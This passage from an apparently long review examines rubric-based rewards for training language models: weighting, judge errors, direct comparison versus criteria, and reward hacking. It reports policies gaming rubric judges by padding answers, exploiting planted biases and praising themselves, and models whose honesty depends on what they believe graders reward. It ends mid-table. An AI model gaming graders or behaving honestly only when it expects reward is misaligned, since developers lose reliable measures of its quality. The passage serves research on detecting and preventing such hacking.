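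The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. How often the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents had described graders as rewarding honesty or completion. The early version was much less affected. A good score on such a test may therefore reflect only what the model believes the test rewards.

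Højmark and colleagues checked their measure on a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched its makers' view that the training had a weaker effect. The evidence that the gap grows during ordinary training comes from only one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or the effect may depend on details of OpenAI's training.

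A theory of when to expect reward-seeking would help decide between these explanations. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They hope these measurements will let researchers test arguments that are still mostly qualitative. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests, more specifically, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

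Suppose a policy gets 10,000 updates, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. Training can reinforce a trick at most 100 times if the trick works on only one kind of task, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards up to 10,000 times, because that habit helps on every kind of task.

Doing the task properly also works across all tasks, provided that the graders reward it. It differs from studying the grader only where a grader is wrong, so the prediction is most worrying for training that combines great variety with unreliable judges. Developers often want varied criteria because they make any single trick less useful. If the toy model is right, that variety also strengthens the incentive to study the grader, unless the criteria are sound.

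## Is judging by explicit criteria better than a direct comparison?

Sound criteria help training only if a judge using them produces better labels than it would by comparing two responses without them. A developer must decide whether to give the judge criteria and whether to have it score each response separately or compare them. Most studies change only one of these choices, or both at once, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

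Yes-or-no criteria are attractive because they seem to avoid the weak points of both older methods. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the judge no longer has to compare two outputs or decide what a 7 out of 10 means.

### From checks to a label

Suppose a rubric for the patient with atrial fibrillation has three criteria, and a judge checks two new explanations, E and F, against each of them.

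| Criterion | Weight | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the raised risk of stroke | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the symptoms that call for an ambulance | 3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unexplained medical terms | 2 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight. Gunjal and colleagues write it as

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

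where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if response y to prompt x meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. F has the higher reward, so the preference label puts F above E.

Raising the weight of the last criterion from 2 to 4 gives E 9/12, or 0.75, and F 8/12, or 0.67, so the label reverses even though none of the judge's answers changed. The heaviest criterion has no influence on this label, because both responses mention stroke. The label depends on whether covering the symptoms that call for an ambulance matters more than using plain language. Whoever set the weights decided that, probably without a pair like this in mind.

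*RubricEval* (2026) points out that the judge's mistakes also carry into the total. With the original weights, three of the six answers in the table would each reverse the label if the judge got that answer wrong.

Rubrics can also subtract points. Suppose this one subtracts 4 points for telling the patient to stop her blood thinner, and F gives that advice. F's reward falls to (8 − 4)/10, or 0.4. The denominator has to leave out the negative weight, or a faultless response would score 10/6. A developer can get the same label by adding 4 points for *not* giving that advice, because the gap between the two responses is the same either way.

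The sign of a criterion's weight should fit its wording. In their instructions for writing rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues asked for common mistakes with negative weights. But in training they gave these "pitfall" criteria a positive weight of 0.9, and they describe them as phrased in positive form. One of their published science criteria requires that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, and has a weight of −1. Applied literally, it would penalise every answer that avoids the mistake.

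A weighted sum also lets many small merits make up for a fatal error. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, describes a Polish study of three model-written court judgments. An examination committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. A language model given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis scored them 85 to 90. A rule that certain errors fail the whole response might have caught these judgments, but Nagl notes the study did not test one.

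Gunjal and colleagues call a verifiable reward a rubric with one criterion because, with a single criterion of weight 1, the formula reduces to r = c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. More criteria allow partial credit. If all sixteen responses to a prompt fail the only criterion, they get the same reward and GRPO gets no training signal, whereas three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 allow seven different rewards.

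### Separate checks or one score?

A judge can check one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses one criterion per call in its main runs to avoid halo effects, where a good overall impression influences the answer to every question.

Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, so checking each criterion in a separate call takes about 120 calls for sixteen responses, as many as comparing every pair once. For groups of this size, scoring needs fewer calls than pairwise comparison only if one call covers several criteria.

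Gunjal and colleagues tested whether checking each criterion separately works better than giving one score based on the whole rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on their medical prompts, and separately on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both. In the "explicit" version, the judge checked each criterion and the formula combined the answers, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. In the "implicit" version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. In the main baseline, the judge gave the same kind of score without a rubric.

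The implicit version did best overall. It beat the baseline by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These gains are relative, so a 31 per cent gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

The rubrics had an unfair advantage over that baseline, because a stronger model had written them from reference answers that the baseline judge never saw. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

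| What the judge had when scoring from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and response | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
| The physicians' own rubric | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone accounts for nearly eight of the twelve points between the first row and the best one. But criteria seem to help even when they add no outside knowledge. When GPT-4o-mini wrote rubrics without reference answers and then judged with them, the policy scored 32.7 after training on a slightly larger set. Apparently, explicit criteria make the judge more consistent in using its existing knowledge.

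The size of the benefit is less certain. With synthetic medical rubrics and four different judges, the gain over scoring without a rubric ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 percentage points. HealthBench also somewhat favours rubric training, because it grades with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't have that problem, is much smaller.

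The weights mattered little. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Weights can reverse individual preference labels, as they did for E and F, without changing the average result. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too generic to help, and mismatched signs may be another reason.

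Other evidence on splitting up the judge's work is mixed. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested whether judges could better decide if a reference text supports an answer by checking each claim in the answer separately or by giving a single verdict guided by a rubric. On one set of questions, the single verdict was more accurate for all four judges, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points. It was also more accurate on a second set, by 1.75 to 7 points, but less accurate on a third. Splitting an answer into claims isn't the same as splitting quality into criteria, but the result is a reason not to assume that smaller questions always get better answers. If a developer uses separate checks, ordinary code should add up the results because, as Nagl notes, language models make mistakes when adding.

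### Checklists as preference labels

Rubric scores can also produce labels for DPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write a checklist for each of 130,000 requests from real conversations, with an importance weight for every item. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train, wrote two responses to each request.

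The 72-billion-parameter model then scored each response from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 samples of each score. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result (0 or 100) with the model's score. They then used the importance weights to combine the item scores into one total for each response.

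They kept only the 40 per cent of pairs with the greatest difference on at least one item, and labelled the response with the higher total as the winner. This rule discards pairs in which the responses are similar on every item, but not pairs whose strengths cancel out. It would almost certainly keep E and F, which would differ by the full 100 points on two items. Yet their totals differ by only 10 points, and a modest change in one weight reverses the label. Also requiring a minimum gap between the totals would remove such cases.

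The table compares the trained models. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows specific instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (with scores here corrected for length) use more general requests.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
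| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The second row is the most informative comparison, because it uses the same judge and the same 25 samples as the checklist method. Training made the model slightly worse on all five tests without checklists and better on all five with them. Some of that difference comes from the checking programs, but the model trained with checklists still scored 73.8 on FollowBench when those programs were left out.

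The title's claim about reward models is too broad. Skywork's reward model produced a better model than checklists did on both tests of general requests, by a large margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists did better on requests that list requirements, as one would expect. The rules for selecting pairs also differed. For the reward models, the researchers kept the pairs with the widest gap in overall reward.

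Skywork was also more accurate on RewardBench, scoring 89.9 per cent on difficult chat pairs against 80.7 for checklists, and 93.0 against 71.4 on safety. Again, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs did not predict which judge would train the better policy.

Grading took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, compared with three hours for training. Using five samples per item instead of 25 cut grading to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, although the model improved less consistently on FollowBench.

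### Lawyers who tried both methods

These two studies show that criteria improve scoring, but they can't show that criteria beat direct comparison, because neither included a judge that compares two responses. Comparison may be easier than scoring. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two language models assessed descriptions of how a simulated lander had fared, and both were more accurate when they compared the descriptions than when they scored them. The stronger model was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring, where it gave so many 0s and 9s that half of the pairs from the same stage of training tied.

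The strongest evidence against rubrics comes from a study of human judges led from Stanford, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *JudgmentBench* recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to assess responses to 30 realistic tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. For each task, a lawyer either scored three responses using a rubric written by legal experts or compared all three possible pairs without one.

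Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the responses. The researchers told it to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance, and then measured how well each method recovered that order.

| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order, per cent | 66.9 | 54.2 |
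| Median time per judgment, minutes | 1.92 | 4.73 |

The first row makes the difference look larger than it is for a single judgment. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each lawyer had an independent 66.9 per cent chance of matching the intended order, a majority of 17 would match it 93 per cent of the time. At 54.2 per cent, a majority would match it only 64 per cent of the time. Pooling would therefore turn a gap of 13 points into one of 29. A judge used in training usually labels each pair only once or twice, so the second row is the better guide to what a developer could expect, and it still clearly favours comparison.

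Length may explain much of that win. The response meant to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of pairs. Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons, in which Claude had rewritten the weaker response to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent response fell from 70.3 per cent to 43.7 per cent.

The researchers model these two figures as 50 + Q + L and 50 + Q − L, where L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving for both gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length accounts for about 66 per cent of the original advantage over chance, and if the responses were equally long, the lawyers would prefer the excellent one about 57 per cent of the time. That is close to the rubric's 54.2 per cent, though rubric scores may also depend on length, and nobody repeated the rubric part of the experiment. Not all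 of L is bias, because a longer legal analysis can be better when it covers more exceptions.

The intended order is open to question. It came from instructions to one model, which raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real work tends to be strong in some respects and weak in others. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 confirm that the levels were distinguishable by comparing pairs, which may have slightly favoured comparison in the test. In a follow-up with mixed levels of the six qualities, GPT-5.4 matched the intended order 58 per cent of the time when comparing and 45 per cent when using the rubrics, so comparison's advantage doesn't depend entirely on all six qualities moving together.

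The study also tested only one rubric per task. About three-quarters of the time, responses from different quality levels got the same points on a given criterion. Some rubrics had only two or three criteria, and a sample of five rubrics mostly rewarded completeness, which is a poor measure of depth or nuance. If a "good" and an "excellent" memo both cite the right statute, a criterion about the statute should give them equal points. The result shows that these rubrics missed most of what the instructions had varied, but better rubrics might capture it.

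Eight language models also used both methods, and all of them recovered the intended order better by direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it 89.0 per cent of the time when comparing and 46.5 per cent with the rubrics. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 82.0 and 53.3 per cent. These gaps are much wider than the lawyers', but always picking the longer response would have scored 99.3 per cent, and only the lawyers took the test with reversed lengths.

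Negative criteria can lead a judge to score better responses lower. GPT-5.4 gave more points for merits on average as the intended quality rose (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3), but it also deducted more (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent responses came last. Without the deductions, excellent responses had a higher average score than intermediate ones on 83 per cent of tasks, compared with 37 per cent when the deductions counted. A longer response offers more places to find fault, so a rubric that subtracts points for each fault can reward brevity.

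### The same rubric for both methods

JudgmentBench changed both of the developer's choices at once, because its lawyers used criteria when scoring but not when comparing. Nagl reviews a study by Cope and colleagues that tested both scoring and comparing with the same criteria. GPT-5 graded 205 students' answers from four US law-school finals. Its grades correlated with the professors' grades at 0.66 to 0.80 when it had only an open prompt, and at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric. Neither comparing answers in pairs with the rubric nor scoring each element separately did better than scoring whole answers with it.

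This suggests that the information the judge has about the task matters more than whether it scores or compares. The students' answers also varied naturally, including in which legal issues they noticed, and rubrics are good at detecting that kind of difference. But the professor who supplied the rubric also set the grades, so the test favoured the rubric, much as JudgmentBench may have favoured comparison.

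A rubric doesn't always help, even on exams. In a German study that Nagl also reviews, a grading scheme and a sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with the instructor on public-law papers from 0.58 to 0.91, but lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

Nagl still prefers rubrics for exams, because a bare preference gives the student no reasons and no grade that would hold in a different class. These objections matter less in training, where only relative quality counts and the policy isn't trained on the reasons. But the developer might use the reasons if a policy starts writing strange responses, because a record of which criteria the responses met is a good place to look for the cause, and a list of wins and losses is very little help.

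### Comparing criterion by criterion

A judge can also use criteria to structure a comparison. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, several of whom had worked on *Writing-Zero*, have the judge first list the main differences between two responses. It then writes weighted criteria that address those differences, following a fixed set of general principles. On each criterion, it gives the first response a verdict v from −2 (much worse than the second) to +2 (much better), and code combines the verdicts:

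s = Σ wₖ vₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose the judge finds E and F equal on stroke (0), E much worse on ambulance symptoms (−2) and E slightly better on plain language (+1). With weights of 5, 3 and 2, E's score is (0 − 6 + 2)/10 = −0.4, so F wins. Raising the last weight to 4 gives −0.17, and F still wins. In the yes-or-no version, the same change reversed the label because a slight difference that crossed the line between yes and no counted as much as a large one.

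Some requirements don't need a comparison, such as a word limit. The system checks these separately for each response and adds the results to the reward:

R = s + γ Σ φ

Each φ is +1 if the response passes a check and −1 if it fails, and γ sets how much the checks count. A developer can also make a check mandatory, so that good style can't compensate for failing it.

Jia and colleagues tested several versions of the system with the same judge, Qwen3-235B, on benchmarks made up of response pairs in which one response is known or judged to be better. The full system averaged 89.4 per cent across four benchmarks, and a version that scored each response separately averaged 86.1 per cent. The table gives results for the two benchmarks on which they tested the most versions.

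| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Without listing the differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the request alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each response scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |

In the third row, the judge had to choose the criteria before it saw the responses, and the system did about as well as separate scoring. That fits the US exams, where the professor had fixed the rubric in advance and pairwise judging did not improve the results. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing criteria to separate the two particular responses, which isn't possible when the rubric is written beforehand. This would also explain why responses tied on so many of JudgmentBench's criteria.

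Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that sees the responses before writing criteria may form a preference first, and the criteria could then merely justify it. Another problem arises in training, where the system compares every response with one reference drawn from the same group but uses different criteria for each comparison. E's reward might depend on its account of stroke and F's on its tone, yet GRPO treats the two rewards as if they were on the same scale.

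The system nevertheless did better in training than the alternatives. Jia and colleagues trained the same in-house model with three kinds of reward and tested it on five public benchmarks. The model averaged 71.3 with the full system, 69.4 with separate scoring against rubrics and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. Nearly three-quarters of the gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On the other four, the average gain was about one point, and on EQ-Bench the full system did slightly worse than both alternatives. The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring the responses took 45 per cent of each training step.

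## Can a model meet its criteria and still get worse?

A policy can earn more reward from a rubric without giving better answers. This can happen when the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. For example, it might accept that a response "names the symptoms that call for an ambulance" when the response only says that atrial fibrillation can be serious. It can also happen when the rubric omits something that matters. An explanation could meet every criterion by mentioning stroke, listing the emergency symptoms and defining every term, but bury all of this in three pages that also contain a wrong dose. A more accurate judge would credit fewer unmet criteria, but it would still give the three-page answer full marks because the rubric doesn't cover length or dosage.

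Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. They trained on each subject twice and changed only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same responses against the same criteria.

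### How often does the judge give undeserved credit?

On the untrained model's medical responses, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of criteria and the strong judge on 92.1 per cent. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3 per cent of all criteria and wrongly refused 6.8 per cent. Because the untrained model meets only a minority of its criteria, the wrong credits are a large share of all the credits the weak judge gives. If the panel credited 30 criteria out of 100, the weak judge would credit 33 or 34, about 10 of them wrongly.

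To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They listed the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and all three panel members reject criteria that make up 26 of it, the rate is 65 per cent.

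| Training judge | Medicine, per cent | Science, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39 to 65 | Rose from 63 to 75 |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | Stayed between 15 and 21 | Stayed between 19 and 28 |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credits. This is a cautious estimate, because a credit counts as wrong only if no panel member accepts it. In larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

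Part of the rise may come from selection. A policy meets the easy criteria first, so those left late in training are harder, and the judge is more likely to be wrong when it newly credits the policy with meeting one. But the policy also seems to have got worse. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, training with the weak judge raised the score from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, but the score then fell to 27.7 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6.

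### What kinds of mistake do judges make?

GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence explaining each of the 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups. The last column of the table gives an example of each type of error, using the patient with atrial fibrillation.

| Error | Share, per cent | Example from the study | Example for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
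| Accepting part of a requirement as the whole | 36.0 | The criterion asked for three items, each explained, and the judge accepted several examples | The criterion asks for the risk of stroke and its cause, and the response gives only the risk |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6 | The response made a recommendation without the required reason | "Keep taking your blood thinner" earns credit for explaining why stopping is dangerous |
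| Accepting a related point as the exact one | 29.4 | The response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim | A list of common symptoms earns credit for naming the ones that call for an ambulance |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect general limits of checking by rubric. But the method may have contributed to the similarity, because one model wrote all the diagnoses and had instructions to leave out the subject matter.

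The choice of judge matters most for criteria that are open to dispute. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a test of 18 judges on the harder half of such criteria. The judges scored between 55.7 and 84.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 per cent. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

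| Quality, judged without the rubric | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average response had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The overall rating fell less with a strong judge. In a comparison of all four runs, it fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

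Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. A presence-based criterion, such as "lists at least three symptoms", gives credit for including something. An absence-based criterion gives credit for avoiding a fault, such as making up eligibility rules. When the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, presence-based criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6 per cent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

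During training, the share of presence-based criteria the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, rose most, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. Weighted by their share of the rubric, the presence-based gains added about 13.4 points to the reward and the absence-based losses subtracted 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every absence-based criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points.

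Some rubrics directly reward false statements. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example in which the evidence could not establish the probability that a measure had prevented something. Under a model-written rubric, a response that gave a definite answer of 0.0 per cent scored 64 points higher than an honest one.

### How strong is this evidence?

The evidence from Scale AI is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train on rubrics with a different balance of criteria, and they ran each setting only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the results.

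The instructions to the judges without a rubric also favoured short answers. Judges had to score correctness by the number of false claims, giving 5 for one or two and 3 for three or four. If 5 per cent of claims are false, a response with 20 claims has one error and scores 5, while a response with 60 has three and scores 3. The trained policy's errors seem to have increased in roughly this way. When its responses to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Judges also had to score a long list with several mistakes lower than a shorter, fully accurate response. That preference is sensible for medical advice, but it means that the judges without a rubric were still applying criteria from their instructions.

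HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of the weight on absence-based criteria. On its prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects fit the better balance. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so their balance can't explain why its answers deteriorated less.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested the explanation directly by training the same model on the same medical prompts, with a newer judge and several different rewards. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained policy with the untrained model, using the same rubric-free instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used.

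| Reward | Wins against the untrained model, per cent | Share of rubric met, per cent | Length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 22.6 | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric | 3.1 | 35.7 | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus general criteria for necessity and correctness | 4.3 | 37.6 | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5 | 36.4 | 9,106 |
| Rubric combined with precision | 68.0 | 32.5 | 3,533 |

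Precision here is the share of a response's sentences that are both necessary and correct. With P for precision and R for the share of the rubric that the response meets, the reward is

2PR / (P + R)

A response that meets 80 per cent of its rubric but has a precision of 25 per cent scores 0.38. Cutting filler until precision reaches 50 per cent raises the score to 0.62. Each unnecessary or false sentence therefore lowers the score, even if no criterion mentions it. Giving more weight to the existing absence-based criteria barely helped, probably because they cover so few of the possible faults. The experiment supports the idea that the rubrics leave out important faults, but also shows that reweighting the criteria isn't enough.

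*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the decline to the weighted sum, which has the same weakness here as it did with the Polish court judgments. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Training Qwen3-4B on such rewards raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether an answer suits the user's situation. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

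Grouping the same criteria and giving credit only if a response met every criterion in a group raised the second score to 34.9. A tighter length limit left it at 27.1. Both scores are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most results in this area. But grouping recovered only about a third of the loss, so adding up separate criteria can't explain all of it.

The same paper shows how much judges without a rubric can disagree. Two such judges chose between the untrained and trained models, with ties and inconsistent verdicts left out. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model 65.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 93.6 per cent. In science, the figures were 1.2 and 90.3 per cent. The judge's instructions can also change the result. One of Ryu and colleagues' policies won 20.7 per cent of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and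 88.6 per cent under another set. The evidence that rubric training made answers worse is therefore much stronger in medicine, where both judges and the physicians' criteria support that conclusion, than in science.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, have it write ten responses to each of 300 requests, and then calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses when it doesn't have the rubric:

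gap = average over tokens of [ln π(token without the rubric) − ln π(token with the rubric)]

If the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means a typical token is about 26 per cent less likely without the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with it.

The responses written with the rubric make a good target because the model already follows a rubric well when it can see one. The panel found that the untrained model met 75 per cent of the medical criteria by weight with the rubric in its prompt and 25 per cent without it. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 38 per cent.

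With the weak judges, the gap stopped closing partway through training, near the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The correlation between the gap and the panel's scores was at least 0.91 in all four runs. Using the gap to decide when to stop training would have had a modest practical benefit. In medical training with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have left the policy at most 0.13 points below the panel's best score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points below if training had stopped when the training judge's reward peaked.

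The gap only measures how close the policy has come to following the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric omits. With the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when reward hacking began or which of the judge's faults caused it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment with a deliberately planted fault in the judging. One judge scores each response against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a chosen feature. The feature can be particular words, a warm tone, a fixed format or praise of the response itself.

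They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, with one planted bias per run. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They marked its start as the step where the total reward had clearly pulled away from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring responses.

| Planted preference | Prompts | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of hacking, step |
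|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and poor responses. If it appears in 20 per cent of good responses (odds of 0.25) and 30 per cent of poor ones (odds of 0.43), the ratio is 0.58. On each set of prompts, the policy started exploiting a feature sooner if the feature was already more common in good responses. This is probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the good content. There were only six runs, but the pattern would help explain why padding is such a common form of hacking, since thorough answers tend to be longer.

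Once hacking began, the share of responses with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to produce. Qwen3-4B produced it 66 per cent of the time when asked directly, compared with 95 per cent or more for the other features.

The damage was no milder when it started late. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, below the initial 42.8. The policy that exploited words scored 44.4, and the one that exploited tone scored 43.2.

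Researchers can also use CHERRL to test methods of detecting hacking, because they know when it starts. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for a growing pattern, without access to the planted bonus. Its best version detected all six cases, and its estimate of when hacking started was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which read a few samples from each checkpoint in isolation, missed three of the six. Real biases would probably be harder to find, because they occur in combination and are often weaker than the planted bonus, which was as large as the rubric score a response needed to count as successful.

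### Hiding some of the criteria

If a policy earns reward by exploiting the same criteria at every training step, one remedy is to vary which criteria are used. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, and it uses the full rubric for the final evaluation.

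Explanations E and F show how this affects a single step. With all three criteria, E scored 0.7 and F scored 0.8. Without the criterion on ambulance symptoms, E would score 1.0 and F about 0.71, so the preference would reverse. The real method always keeps at least three criteria, and its medical rubrics average about 30. Over many steps these changes largely average out. A response that is better on many criteria is preferred under almost any selection, but if its advantage depends on a single criterion, it is preferred only when that criterion is present.

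Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and evaluated them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, on two other sets of prompts with their own rubrics. Without dropout, the reference judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. The table gives the reference judge's average scores late in training, from steps 400 to 600.

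| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30 per cent hidden | About 50 per cent hidden |
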